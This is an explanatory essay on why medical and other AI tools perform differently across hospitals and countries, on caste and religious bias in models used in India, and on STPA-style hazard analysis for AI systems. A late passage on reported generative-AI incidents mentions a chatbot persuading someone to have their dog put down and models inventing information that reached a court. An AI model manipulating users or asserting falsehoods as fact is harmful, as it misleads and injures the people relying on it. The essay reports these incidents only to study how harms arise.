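A detector can become much less useful in a new place even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

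| | Hospital where 10% have the condition | Hospital where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 8 of 107, or 7% |

Doctors in the first hospital find a real case for about every two alarms they check. In the second, they check about 13 alarms for each real case, and they may well start ignoring the alarms. The vendor could accurately quote the same sensitivity and specificity to both hospitals. The hospitals differ in *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are right, and nobody can work that out without knowing how common the condition is locally.

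In practice, sensitivity and specificity change between places too, because patients, equipment and working habits differ.

### Predicting sepsis in American hospitals

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent.

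The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.63 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of stays, one with sepsis and one without, the model would score the one with sepsis higher 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With alerts set for scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It flagged the other 843, so about 12 per cent of its alerts were right. Only 183 of those 843 cases involved a patient who had not received timely antibiotics.

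Much of the fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 probably came from differences in how the model was tested, rather than from moving it to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore been trained partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong given that definition.

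Comparisons that use one method across several hospitals are better evidence of how a model's performance varies by place. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. By the arithmetic above, a higher rate of sepsis makes each alarm more likely to be right if the model is equally good everywhere, but hospitals with more sepsis also have patients on whom the model performs worse.

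*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of this first model and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7 per cent of the variation between results to something other than chance. Chance plays little part in samples this large (922,754 in total), so even modest differences between results would produce a high percentage.

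#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each health system can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it before switching it on. For a fair comparison, they set each system's alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

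| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, but a threshold chosen for one system can work badly in another. Michigan would have caught fewer of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

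MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet its alarms were wrong more often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and specificity had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right.

Some of the differences come from hospital routine. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues had to leave out 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10 per cent of Emory's. How quickly a laboratory returns a blood test therefore helps determine how many patients the model can help, and changing the model would not make the laboratory faster.

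The study counted sepsis only in patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection, so it left out cases that everyone missed. It was not designed to show whether the model saved lives. It also cannot separate the benefit of local adjustment from that of Epic's other improvements, because no site ran the new version unadjusted. By Epic's own count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

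Important differences can occur within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services within one institution. In the emergency department, 95 per cent of the clinical measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 38 per cent in intensive care, though significance also depends on how many patients each service had. Machine-learning models handled this variation better than scores based on fixed rules.

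### Eye screening in Thailand and India

An accurate model can also cause problems because of conditions in the building where it is used. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait ten weeks for a specialist's opinion. Google's model could give an answer in ten minutes and was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used the model.

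Over eight months of visits, the researchers found that lighting varied between clinics and affected the photographs. The model was designed to reject poor images, and MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit rejected images that looked healthy to them. The clinics also had to upload every image, and one nurse with a slow connection screened only ten patients in two hours.

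The researchers addressed the problem by changing the procedure. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records, so the clinic no longer referred everyone automatically.

The model itself performed well in a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). It detected 91.4 per cent of cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked the same images. Both had a specificity of about 95 per cent. Someone who had read only the field study would probably have underestimated the tool, but the trial's accuracy figures don't show the wasted journeys.

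Later evidence from India is similar. After a Google system had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked 4,537 randomly chosen images from 45 sites. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0 per cent and specificity 96.4 per cent. Because only 3.7 per cent of patients had severe disease, about half of the alarms for it were correct. The system graded four severe cases as moderate, but it also referred moderate cases, so it referred everyone with severe disease.

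However, the system still could not grade 20.9 per cent of the images, compared with 13.1 per cent for human graders. It rejected nearly a third of the images from patients over 60. Rejection still meant a referral, so older patients bore most of the inconvenience. The accuracy figures also exclude images on which three human graders could not agree, which are presumably the hardest to grade.

Results from elsewhere vary more than these two programmes suggest. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a tool on 343 people at a community health centre in India. The tool detected 78.9 per cent of the eyes that needed referral, but only about 9 of 34 with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* describes a model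 trained on Singaporean images that achieved an AUC of 0.973 in Zambia, which suggests that distance is a poor guide to whether a model will work elsewhere. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies in which camera type and income level explained part of the variation.

### Which kinds of unfairness to look for

A fairness test designed for one place can also fail in another, because the tester has to choose which groups to compare. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked on social justice or with marginalised Indian communities, and examined how organisations were using AI in India. Most research on fairness concerned race and gender, usually in the United States. In India, a tester would also need to consider religion and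 caste, the hereditary ranking that places Dalits at the bottom.

The clues to a person's group differ as well. American researchers can often treat a postcode as a sign of race, because of past segregation. In India, postcodes are a weaker clue because many contain both slums and expensive houses, but a surname can reveal someone's caste or religion. A tester who removed postcodes from Indian data and kept surnames would therefore leave in the more revealing clue.

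Fairness tests usually also assume that each record describes one person. But Indian women often borrowed phones, and men often answered household surveys for them, so a woman's record could describe her husband's habits. Half the population had no internet access and left few records. Some lending apps judged people by whether they phoned their parents every day or had more than 58 contacts. Women in one interviewee's research avoided this scoring by borrowing in the names of male relatives, which would have made men look like better customers in the data.

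Even the standard of fairness may need to change from place to place. India's constitution provides for "reservations", quotas for groups that have long faced discrimination, and nearly all the interviewees raised them as a possible basis for fair algorithms. American courts have struck down various quotas, so a developer could build a quota into a model that would be lawful in India but unlawful in the United States.

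Retraining a model on local data does not always fix it. Police in eight Indian states used a face recognition service whose makers had retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars. Film stars are mostly fair-skinned and conventionally attractive, so the photographs did not represent the people police were likely to stop. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that adapting a model's fairness to India can be "window dressing" if people still have no one to complain to. They relied on experts' accounts and did not measure how often any of these failures occurred.

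In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model already dated by then, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They compared the characters' religions and castes with official population figures. Dominant groups appeared far more often than would match their share of the population, and asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced the gap only slightly and inconsistently.

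Seth and colleagues suspect that the model exaggerates whatever imbalance is in its training data. Suppose 60 per cent of the wedding stories in that data were about one group. A model that always produced the most likely story would write only about that group. Adding more varied data might not help until another group became the most likely, and then the model would leave out the first one. This is an inference, because they compared the model's stories with the population, not with the training data.

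Newer systems may still have this problem. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. None of them chose a Dalit surname when asked to name the head of a research lab. When asked to name someone doing "manual scavenging" (removing human waste by hand, which India has banned), Grok chose a surname associated with the Dalit communities forced into that work. Gemini removed the word "Dalit" when it polished a researcher's self-introduction, while Grok was more likely to keep it. The article gives no counts for these answers, and Claude's varied between runs, so the audit is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how common the problem is. The article also reports that India has no binding requirement to audit AI for caste bias.

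Swapping surnames in a prompt is a cheap test, but somebody first had to know which surnames to swap.

### What local checks cost, and when adjustment is enough

Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them locally. Cost is one likely reason. In the Tamil Nadu study, three American ophthalmologists graded each image, more than 13,600 gradings in all, and Brant and colleagues call the process costly. The grading found 146 severe cases, and the margin of error on the sensitivity still ran from 92.6 to 99.2 per cent. The 45 sites averaged about three severe cases each, far too few to show whether a particular clinic was doing badly.

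Checking is even harder when the condition is rare. To measure a sensitivity of about 80 per cent to within 8 points either way, a hospital needs roughly 100 patients who have the condition. To find them, it must establish the true diagnosis of about 1,000 people if 10 per cent of patients have the condition, or about 10,000 if 1 per cent do. A small clinic could not do this alone, though several similar clinics could pool their results.

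Checking only the alarms takes much less work. A clinic that follows up 200 of them can estimate the share that were correct to within about 7 percentage points. It will learn nothing about the cases the model missed, so it should also examine some patients who triggered no alarm. Counting the images the model rejects and measuring how long patients wait takes almost no effort, and would have exposed most of the trouble in Thailand.

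A site that finds a problem may be able to *recalibrate* the model, which means correcting the risk it reports or moving the alert threshold without retraining it. The detector in the first example raises an alarm for 80 per cent of people with the condition and 10 per cent of people without it, so an alarm multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by eight. Where 10 per cent of people have the condition, an alarm raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, or a 47 per cent chance. Where 1 per cent have it, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, or a 7 per cent chance. To make this correction, a hospital needs only a decent estimate of how common the condition is among its own patients.

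Recalibration is enough when the model still ranks patients in roughly the right order and only the rate of illness has changed. Doctors then know how seriously to take an alarm, but the number of false alarms stays the same unless the hospital also raises the threshold and accepts more missed cases. If the signs of illness differ, as they did between the emergency department and intensive care, the ranking is wrong and the hospital needs to retrain the model on local records.

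Retraining needs more data, and the data must be good. If a hospital retrained a sepsis model on its own billing codes, the model would predict how the hospital bills for sepsis rather than which patients have it. Neither method helps when the problem is poor lighting, a bad internet connection or having no one to complain to.

Local retraining also makes the model harder to oversee. Each of the 95 organisations using Epic's new version may be running a slightly different model, so a good result in Ohio does not show that the model in Oregon works well. A hospital that retrains a model becomes one of its developers and takes on some of the duty to explain it.

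### Following the costs to other places

All the checks so far take place where people use the system. Labelling offices and data centres are sites too, though the people who work there may never see the product. Sometimes even the people a system judges live far from those it was designed around, as when British exam grading affected students in Bangladesh.

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, propose a way to bring the natural environment into an audit. They add ecology to the social and technical parts of a system. An auditor would then examine three "couplings", or two-way influences:

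- *Social-ecological* couplings connect people and nature. A community may depend on a river for its water, for instance, and its habits affect the river.
- *Ecological-technological* couplings connect nature and machines. Hot weather increases the energy that buildings need for cooling, and the cooling equipment makes the city hotter still.
- *Social-technological* couplings connect people and machines, and are the ones that sociotechnical research already studies.

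They combine these couplings with concerns from the environmental justice movement, which has long asked who lives near pollution and who had a say in putting it there. This raises open questions. The table below groups some of them by subject and adds who would probably know the answer.

| Subject | What an auditor would ask | Who probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | What did mining for the hardware do to land and people? | Chip makers and their suppliers |
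| Energy | How much does the computing use, and does it affect anyone else's access? | Cloud companies, electricity suppliers |
| Water | Does the system change local people's access to water, or pollute it? | Cloud companies, water utilities |
| Waste | Where does discarded equipment end up? | Cloud companies, recyclers |
| Local communities | How do the effects differ between places, and who gets to see the data? | Residents, local officials |

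An auditor applying the framework to the Thai eye clinics would trace each uploaded photograph to the data centre that processed it and ask where the centre was, what cooled it and who lived nearby. The auditor would also count the extra journeys patients made because the model rejected their images.

Rakova and Dobbe object to treating a carbon footprint as the whole of AI's environmental impact, and the argument about place is strongest here. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so a single total is informative. The effect of water use depends on the local supply, which an audit that reported only the total would miss. For example, a data centre that draws 3 million litres a day would use half a per cent of the water in a city that supplies 600 million litres a day, but 15 per cent in a town that supplies 20 million. In a drought, the town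 may have to choose between supplying the data centre and supplying its farms.

They recommend that audits use more kinds of evidence and report disagreements instead of a single verdict, that people have a real way to seek redress, and that auditors assess effects in particular places together with the people who live there. They point to a British exercise in which specialists and members of the public together compared ways of disposing of radioactive waste. They also cite a licence that Māori in New Zealand developed for their data, which requires any benefits from the data to go back to their source.

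The framework includes no example of a completed audit and no guidance on which questions matter most or when to stop. It may also address a less important problem than the ones auditors face. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people involved in algorithmic auditing, whose greatest difficulties were that organisations did not want audits and that nobody could enforce the findings. A longer list of questions would not help with either difficulty, and might make companies more reluctant to be audited.

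### Whether ordinary regulation should deal with these costs

One could reasonably object that none of this is a matter for AI accountability. A data centre uses the same water whether it is running a chatbot or storing photographs, and an auditor who knows about error rates is unlikely to know much about groundwater. Environmental agencies have the expertise and legal powers to deal with water use, and labour inspectors have the same for working conditions.

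The objection is largely right about water and electricity, because one data centre can serve thousands of products. Suppose an eye-screening tool accounts for a thousandth of the computing at the data centre that draws 3 million litres a day. Its share is 3,000 litres a day, which any auditor would call trivial. The auditors of the other products could each say the same while the town ran short of water. The total matters, so the body that licenses the whole site is in the best position to act. An audit of one AI system can still help by recording which data centres the system relies on and how much computing it needs.

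Labour is easier to trace to a particular system. For example, Kenyan workers labelled abusive text for OpenAI to build one filter. A labour inspector in Nairobi can visit the outsourcing firm, but probably has little power over OpenAI in California, whose order and budget shaped the work. Somebody therefore also has to question OpenAI, and AI auditors can do that.

Working conditions are also a technical matter, because they can affect the quality of the data. Sambasivan and colleagues report that overwork among the frontline staff who collect data for Indian public services sometimes led to errors, and that some workers had made up entries without speaking to the people concerned. An auditor who checked only whether the finished dataset was balanced would miss both the overwork and the made-up entries. Campaigners in India have used public hearings to check official records with the people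 described in them.

The objection also depends on ordinary regulation working. Indian cities including Panchkula and Nagpur gave trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS to sanitation workers, many of them Dalits. Some women avoided using the toilet because they feared the camera would record them. Where labour protection is weak or supervisors ignore it, nobody may deal with such problems if they are left to the usual authorities. But an AI audit cannot replace an inspector who has the power to order the cameras turned off.

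## Looking for hazards before a system is used

Investigators usually trace a harm through time, suppliers and places after somebody has been hurt. Safety engineers try to find hazards earlier, while they are still easy to remove. One of their methods, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits AI systems well because it covers people and organisations as well as machines.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA from a theory of accidents she proposed in the early 2000s. The theory treats an accident as a loss of control, meaning that someone or something failed to keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even when every part works, whereas older theories treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes another to break. Engineers use STPA widely in aviation and other dangerous industries, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches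 to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that they have only recently begun to apply it to the most advanced AI.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to machine learning. They developed the resulting method, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), by analysing a sepsis warning system, an insulin pump and an image generator.

### The four steps, worked through on one case

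A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model to predict late-onset sepsis in pre-term infants. This illness appears after the first week of life and looks much like other newborn conditions. A blood culture often confirms it only when it is well advanced, so doctors tend to give antibiotics on suspicion, and these have side effects. The model is meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything. When Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed it, it was running in "shadow mode", meaning it made predictions that doctors did not act on.

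#### Step 1: losses and hazards

A *loss* means losing something that a stakeholder values. The analyst lists the people with a stake in the system, works out what each values, and writes down about four to six losses. For the sepsis model, these were the loss of the infant's life or health, staff time, the reputation of doctors and the hospital, the patient's privacy, and the quality of care.

The analyst then draws a boundary around parts of the system that its designers can influence. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew three boundaries for this case, around data collection, model development and clinical use. Within each boundary, the analyst looks for *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. One hazard in clinical use is that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late. This is not yet a loss, because the infant may still recover.

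One hazard they listed for data collection is that the training data include clinical features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Epic's first sepsis model had a very similar fault. The similarity shows why it is useful to draw a boundary around data collection. It does not prove that the method would have caught Epic's fault, because they listed the hazard after researchers had published the problem.

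#### Step 2: the control diagram

A *controller* is a person, organisation or algorithm that makes decisions to keep something else, the *controlled process*, within limits. It does this through *control actions*, such as orders or settings, and receives *feedback* about the results. It also has a *process model*, its picture of the controlled process, which in a person is a set of beliefs.

A thermostat is a simple controller. Its control action is to switch the heating on or off, its feedback comes from a thermometer, and its process model is the recorded temperature of the room. If someone puts the thermometer next to an oven, the process model will be wrong and the house will stay cold, although nothing has broken.

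In the hospital, the physician is a controller who orders tests and prescribes treatment. The feedback includes the infant's symptoms, the laboratory's results and the model's alarms. The positions of the physician and the warning system in the diagram depend on hospital policy. If physicians may ignore an alarm, it is only feedback, and the physician sits at the top. If the hospital requires them to use the warning system, the alarm becomes a control action and the system sits above the physician. Even though the software is the same, a false alarm that a physician could have dismissed under the first policy may lead to a needless test under the second.

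#### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst goes through the control actions and considers four ways in which each could create a hazard:

- The controller does not take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes it when it is harmful, or does it incorrectly.
- The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller continues it for too long or stops too soon.

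A full description of an *unsafe control action* has five parts: its source, its type, the action, its context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because whether ordering a blood test is safe depends on the circumstances. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found twelve unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the sepsis model.

#### Step 4: loss scenarios

A *loss scenario* explains why a controller might take an unsafe control action. The analyst checks for possible causes such as missing or late feedback, a wrong process model, a bad decision rule in the controller, and equipment failure. Each unsafe control action usually has several loss scenarios.

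The analyst's last task is to write requirements that would prevent the scenarios. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, counts this as a fifth step, but the PHASE guideline leaves it out. An analyst can start by writing the opposite of the hazard as a requirement, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does. For the sepsis model, this gives "the physician must diagnose sepsis in time", which is true but too general to act on, so the analyst uses the scenario to make it specific.

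The table shows one example from the sepsis analysis, from loss to requirement. The loss, the hazard and the outline of the scenario come from Rismani, Dobbe and Moon. The exact context and the requirement are one possible way to complete the example.

| Part of the analysis | Sepsis case |
|---|---|
| Loss | An infant dies or suffers lasting injury |
| Hazard | The physician diagnoses late-onset sepsis too late |
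| Control loop | The physician orders tests and treatment for the infant, and receives symptoms, test results and alarms as feedback |
| Unsafe control action: source | The physician |
| Type | Too late |
| Control action | Ordering a blood culture |
| Context | The infant has mild symptoms that could be sepsis, and the model has raised no alarm |
| Link to hazard | The delay makes the diagnosis late |
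| Loss scenario | The model has missed the case, and the physician waits in the belief that no alarm means low risk |
| Requirement | Physicians must order a test when symptoms call for one, whether or not there is an alarm, and the hospital must tell them what share of cases the model misses |

A test of the model would show how many cases it misses, but not that physicians are reassured when it raises no alarm. To check whether the requirement is being met, the head of the ward could look up infants who had symptoms but no alarm and see how long they waited for a test. If an infant came to harm, an investigator could use the diagram to work out whether the problem began with the data, the model, the physician's understanding of the model, or a combination of these.

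### Insulin pumps and image generators

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's glucose and pumps insulin automatically. Researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning algorithm to tailor the dose to each patient. Nobody approves each dose, so the algorithm is itself a controller. The hazards, too much insulin or too little, are easy to define. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found 17 unsafe control actions within the device, with causes such as a faulty glucose sensor, a damaged tube or a badly designed reward.

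None of the 17 directly involved a social or ethical risk, so an analyst who looked only at the device would have concluded that the problem was purely technical. Social and ethical risks appeared only when the analysts extended the analysis to the device's design and its use in care. During design, a narrow training environment could leave out some groups of patients, and the algorithm would then dose them badly. During care, a physician could prescribe the device to someone it does not suit.

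The analysis can also go out of date if an algorithm keeps learning. Engineers have traditionally used STPA on machines with fixed abilities, so PHASE adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or a new use outpaces the safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* similarly requires that safeguards for advanced AI always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is hard to satisfy because somebody has to know what those capabilities are and keep measuring them.

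The hard part of analysing the image generator was defining its use, because people can do so many things with it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon limited use to a filmmaker who generates storyboard pictures to show a client. They could then identify who might stop a false or harmful image from reaching the public, and at what point. They also examined how a company prepares the training data and builds the product. Many of the unsafe control actions in that process were failures of coordination. For example, the ethics and safety team might send its requirements for filtering the data too late for the product team to use them, perhaps because it had too many reviews to finish before the launch.

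### Starting from the parts

The most common alternative to STPA is an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists the functions of each part, or the steps of a process, and asks how and why each could fail, what would happen, and whether anyone would notice. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

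This number helps a team decide what to fix first, which STPA does not do. But it can mislead. Suppose a missed case of sepsis scores 10 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 240. An unnecessary blood test might score 4, 9 and 7, which multiply to 252. The team would then fix the unnecessary testing first, even though missed sepsis can kill the patient.

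Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on image generators. Each happened to identify 22 problems in preparing training data. Both showed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the tool might then fail to recognise words used by artists from those groups. Only STPA identified late delivery of requirements from one team to another.

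The difference comes partly from which steps the analyst listed. The FMEA covered six filtering steps, so it found failures of filters. An analyst could have found the delay by adding "send the requirements to the product team" as a step. STPA makes this omission less likely because the teams have to appear in the diagram. The same person also led both analyses, so ideas could have carried over from one to the other.

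A better-controlled comparison comes from outside AI. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group applied STPA, FMEA and an older method called fault tree analysis, using each method on a different system. The three systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft.

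| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reported safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA and produced 36 per cent more requirements, so the extra time seems well spent. But the study had only nine group sessions, and 16 of the 21 students had no background in safety analysis. The shares in the top row compare the methods with one another, so they add up to 100 per cent and do not show what proportion of the real dangers any group found.

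### Prompts for losses and scenarios

An analyst can only guard against the losses on the list, and most engineers will think of death and injury before humiliation. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types, with 20 sub-types. The PHASE guideline recommends this taxonomy for the first step. For each type, the table adds a possible loss from an image generator.

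| Type of harm | What it covers | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Demeaning, stereotyped or missing portrayals of social groups | Girls see hardly any pictures of women as engineers |
| Allocative | Unfair distribution of opportunities and money | Illustrators lose paid work to imitations of their style |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups | Some artists spend hours getting a usable picture of their own culture |
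| Interpersonal | Loss of control, safety, health or privacy | Someone puts a classmate's face on a sexual image |
| Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Voters stop trusting genuine photographs |

The image-generator analysis shows why such a list is needed. Its six losses were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, which reflected what artists and developers said they valued. The analysts listed unsafe images as a hazard but linked them to losses such as quality and reputation, and none of the six is a loss to the person whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

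The "interpersonal" row would have supplied the missing loss. But the researchers had shown the artists in their workshops a taxonomy of harms, so a list was evidently not enough. The analyst probably also needs to consult people who don't use the system but could be harmed by it. Shelby and colleagues add that their sources were mostly academic and Eurocentric, and that any taxonomy can discourage people from imagining harms it leaves out.

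To develop loss scenarios, an analyst can draw on *Toward Sociotechnical AI* (Dobbe and Wolters, 2024), which groups 24 weaknesses identified in research on machine learning and system safety into eight dimensions. Each weakness can prompt a question about the sepsis model.

| Dimension | Question about the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Misspecification | Did doctors and developers agree on how early a warning must come to be useful? |
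| Bias and error | Does the model miss more cases among the smallest infants? |
| Interpretation | Do physicians take the absence of an alarm to mean that an infant is well? |
| Performative behaviour | If an alarm leads to antibiotics that prevent sepsis, will later data record it as a false alarm? |
| Adaptation | Do busy staff mute the alarm or find other ways round it? |
| Dynamic change | Has the ward changed its monitors or its mix of patients since training? |
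| Downstream impact | Does a mistaken alarm stay on the infant's record and affect later care? |
| Accountability | Who must respond to an alarm at night, and who reviews missed cases? |

The question about performative behaviour is perhaps the most useful addition, because a diagram of the current ward does not show how the model will change future data. One scenario can involve several dimensions. For instance, a false alarm that no physician spots involves both error and interpretation.

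Dobbe and Wolters checked the dimensions by interviewing people from outside organisations and people involved in two uses of machine learning at banks: email marketing and the detection of financial crime. The interviews are evidence that practitioners recognise the dimensions, but they do not show that analysts find more hazards by using them. They also took place before the boom in generative AI.

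### Comparing the method with real incidents

Researchers can check a method for predicting harm against incidents that have already happened. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. Two researchers recorded who was harmed in each incident and how, and sorted the causes into 14 "failure modes". An incident could have more than one cause.

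| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not anticipate (6) |

These results support looking beyond the model, since failures in use were by far the most common. Some harms also required two failures, as when a model invented information and its user did not check it before it reached a court. In STPA's terms, the user was a controller with a wrong process model.

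The incidents also reveal a gap in the image-generator analysis. Two in five involved malicious use, often forged pictures, voices or videos of real people, and most incidents harmed someone who had not been using the system. The analysis of use included only an honest filmmaker and a client. STPA diagrams can include malicious users, but analysts have to think of including them.

However, none of the 14 failure modes covers a safety team that sends its requirements too late. Reporters rarely learn about such problems, and Li and colleagues note that public reports did not let them examine a system's components or control actions. The incidents therefore can't show whether STPA has its main claimed advantage, which is revealing coordination failures inside a company.

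Reported incidents are not a representative sample of harm either. Sensational events such as deepfakes probably get too much attention and faults in data preparation too little. Employees who secretly use AI at work also have good reason to hide it. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they mostly miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a decline in critical thinking. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed that harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, the researchers treated the decision as a mistake.

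The pattern also depends on the kind of AI. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which found that most were not malicious and harmed the person using the system. An analyst working on a sepsis model should not assume that malicious use is the main danger.

### How much depends on the analyst

The PHASE paper's lead author carried out all three analyses, with help from experts and comments from colleagues. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published article and conversations with two people who had worked on the model. The analysis of clinical use left out nurses and parents for simplicity. This is a serious omission, because nurses and technicians did much of the work with Duke's sepsis tool. STPA lets an analyst include nurses, but it doesn't prevent the analyst from leaving them out.

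Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest comparing lists from several analysts. The overlap between lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The first analyst found 12 of the second's 18, or two thirds. If the two worked independently and all hazards were equally easy to find, the first analyst's 20 would be about two thirds of the total, so the total would be about 30. Together the analysts have listed 26, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are hard for everybody to see, and the calculation would not reveal that both analysts had forgotten the nurses.

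STPA also depends on access to information about the company. The diagrams of the company behind the image generator show only possible arrangements. The researchers based them on interviews and public documents, and had to assume which team was responsible for what. An outside auditor would have to make similar assumptions unless the company cooperated, so outsiders are least able to find the hazards that STPA is best at revealing.

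The time needed is considerable but not prohibitive. The image-generator analysis took one person 30 to 36 hours, or 10 to 12 for each of the three boundaries, on top of three workshops and eight interviews. The insulin analysis involved regular meetings with two specialists for seven or eight months. A company would have to repeat some of this work after every major update.

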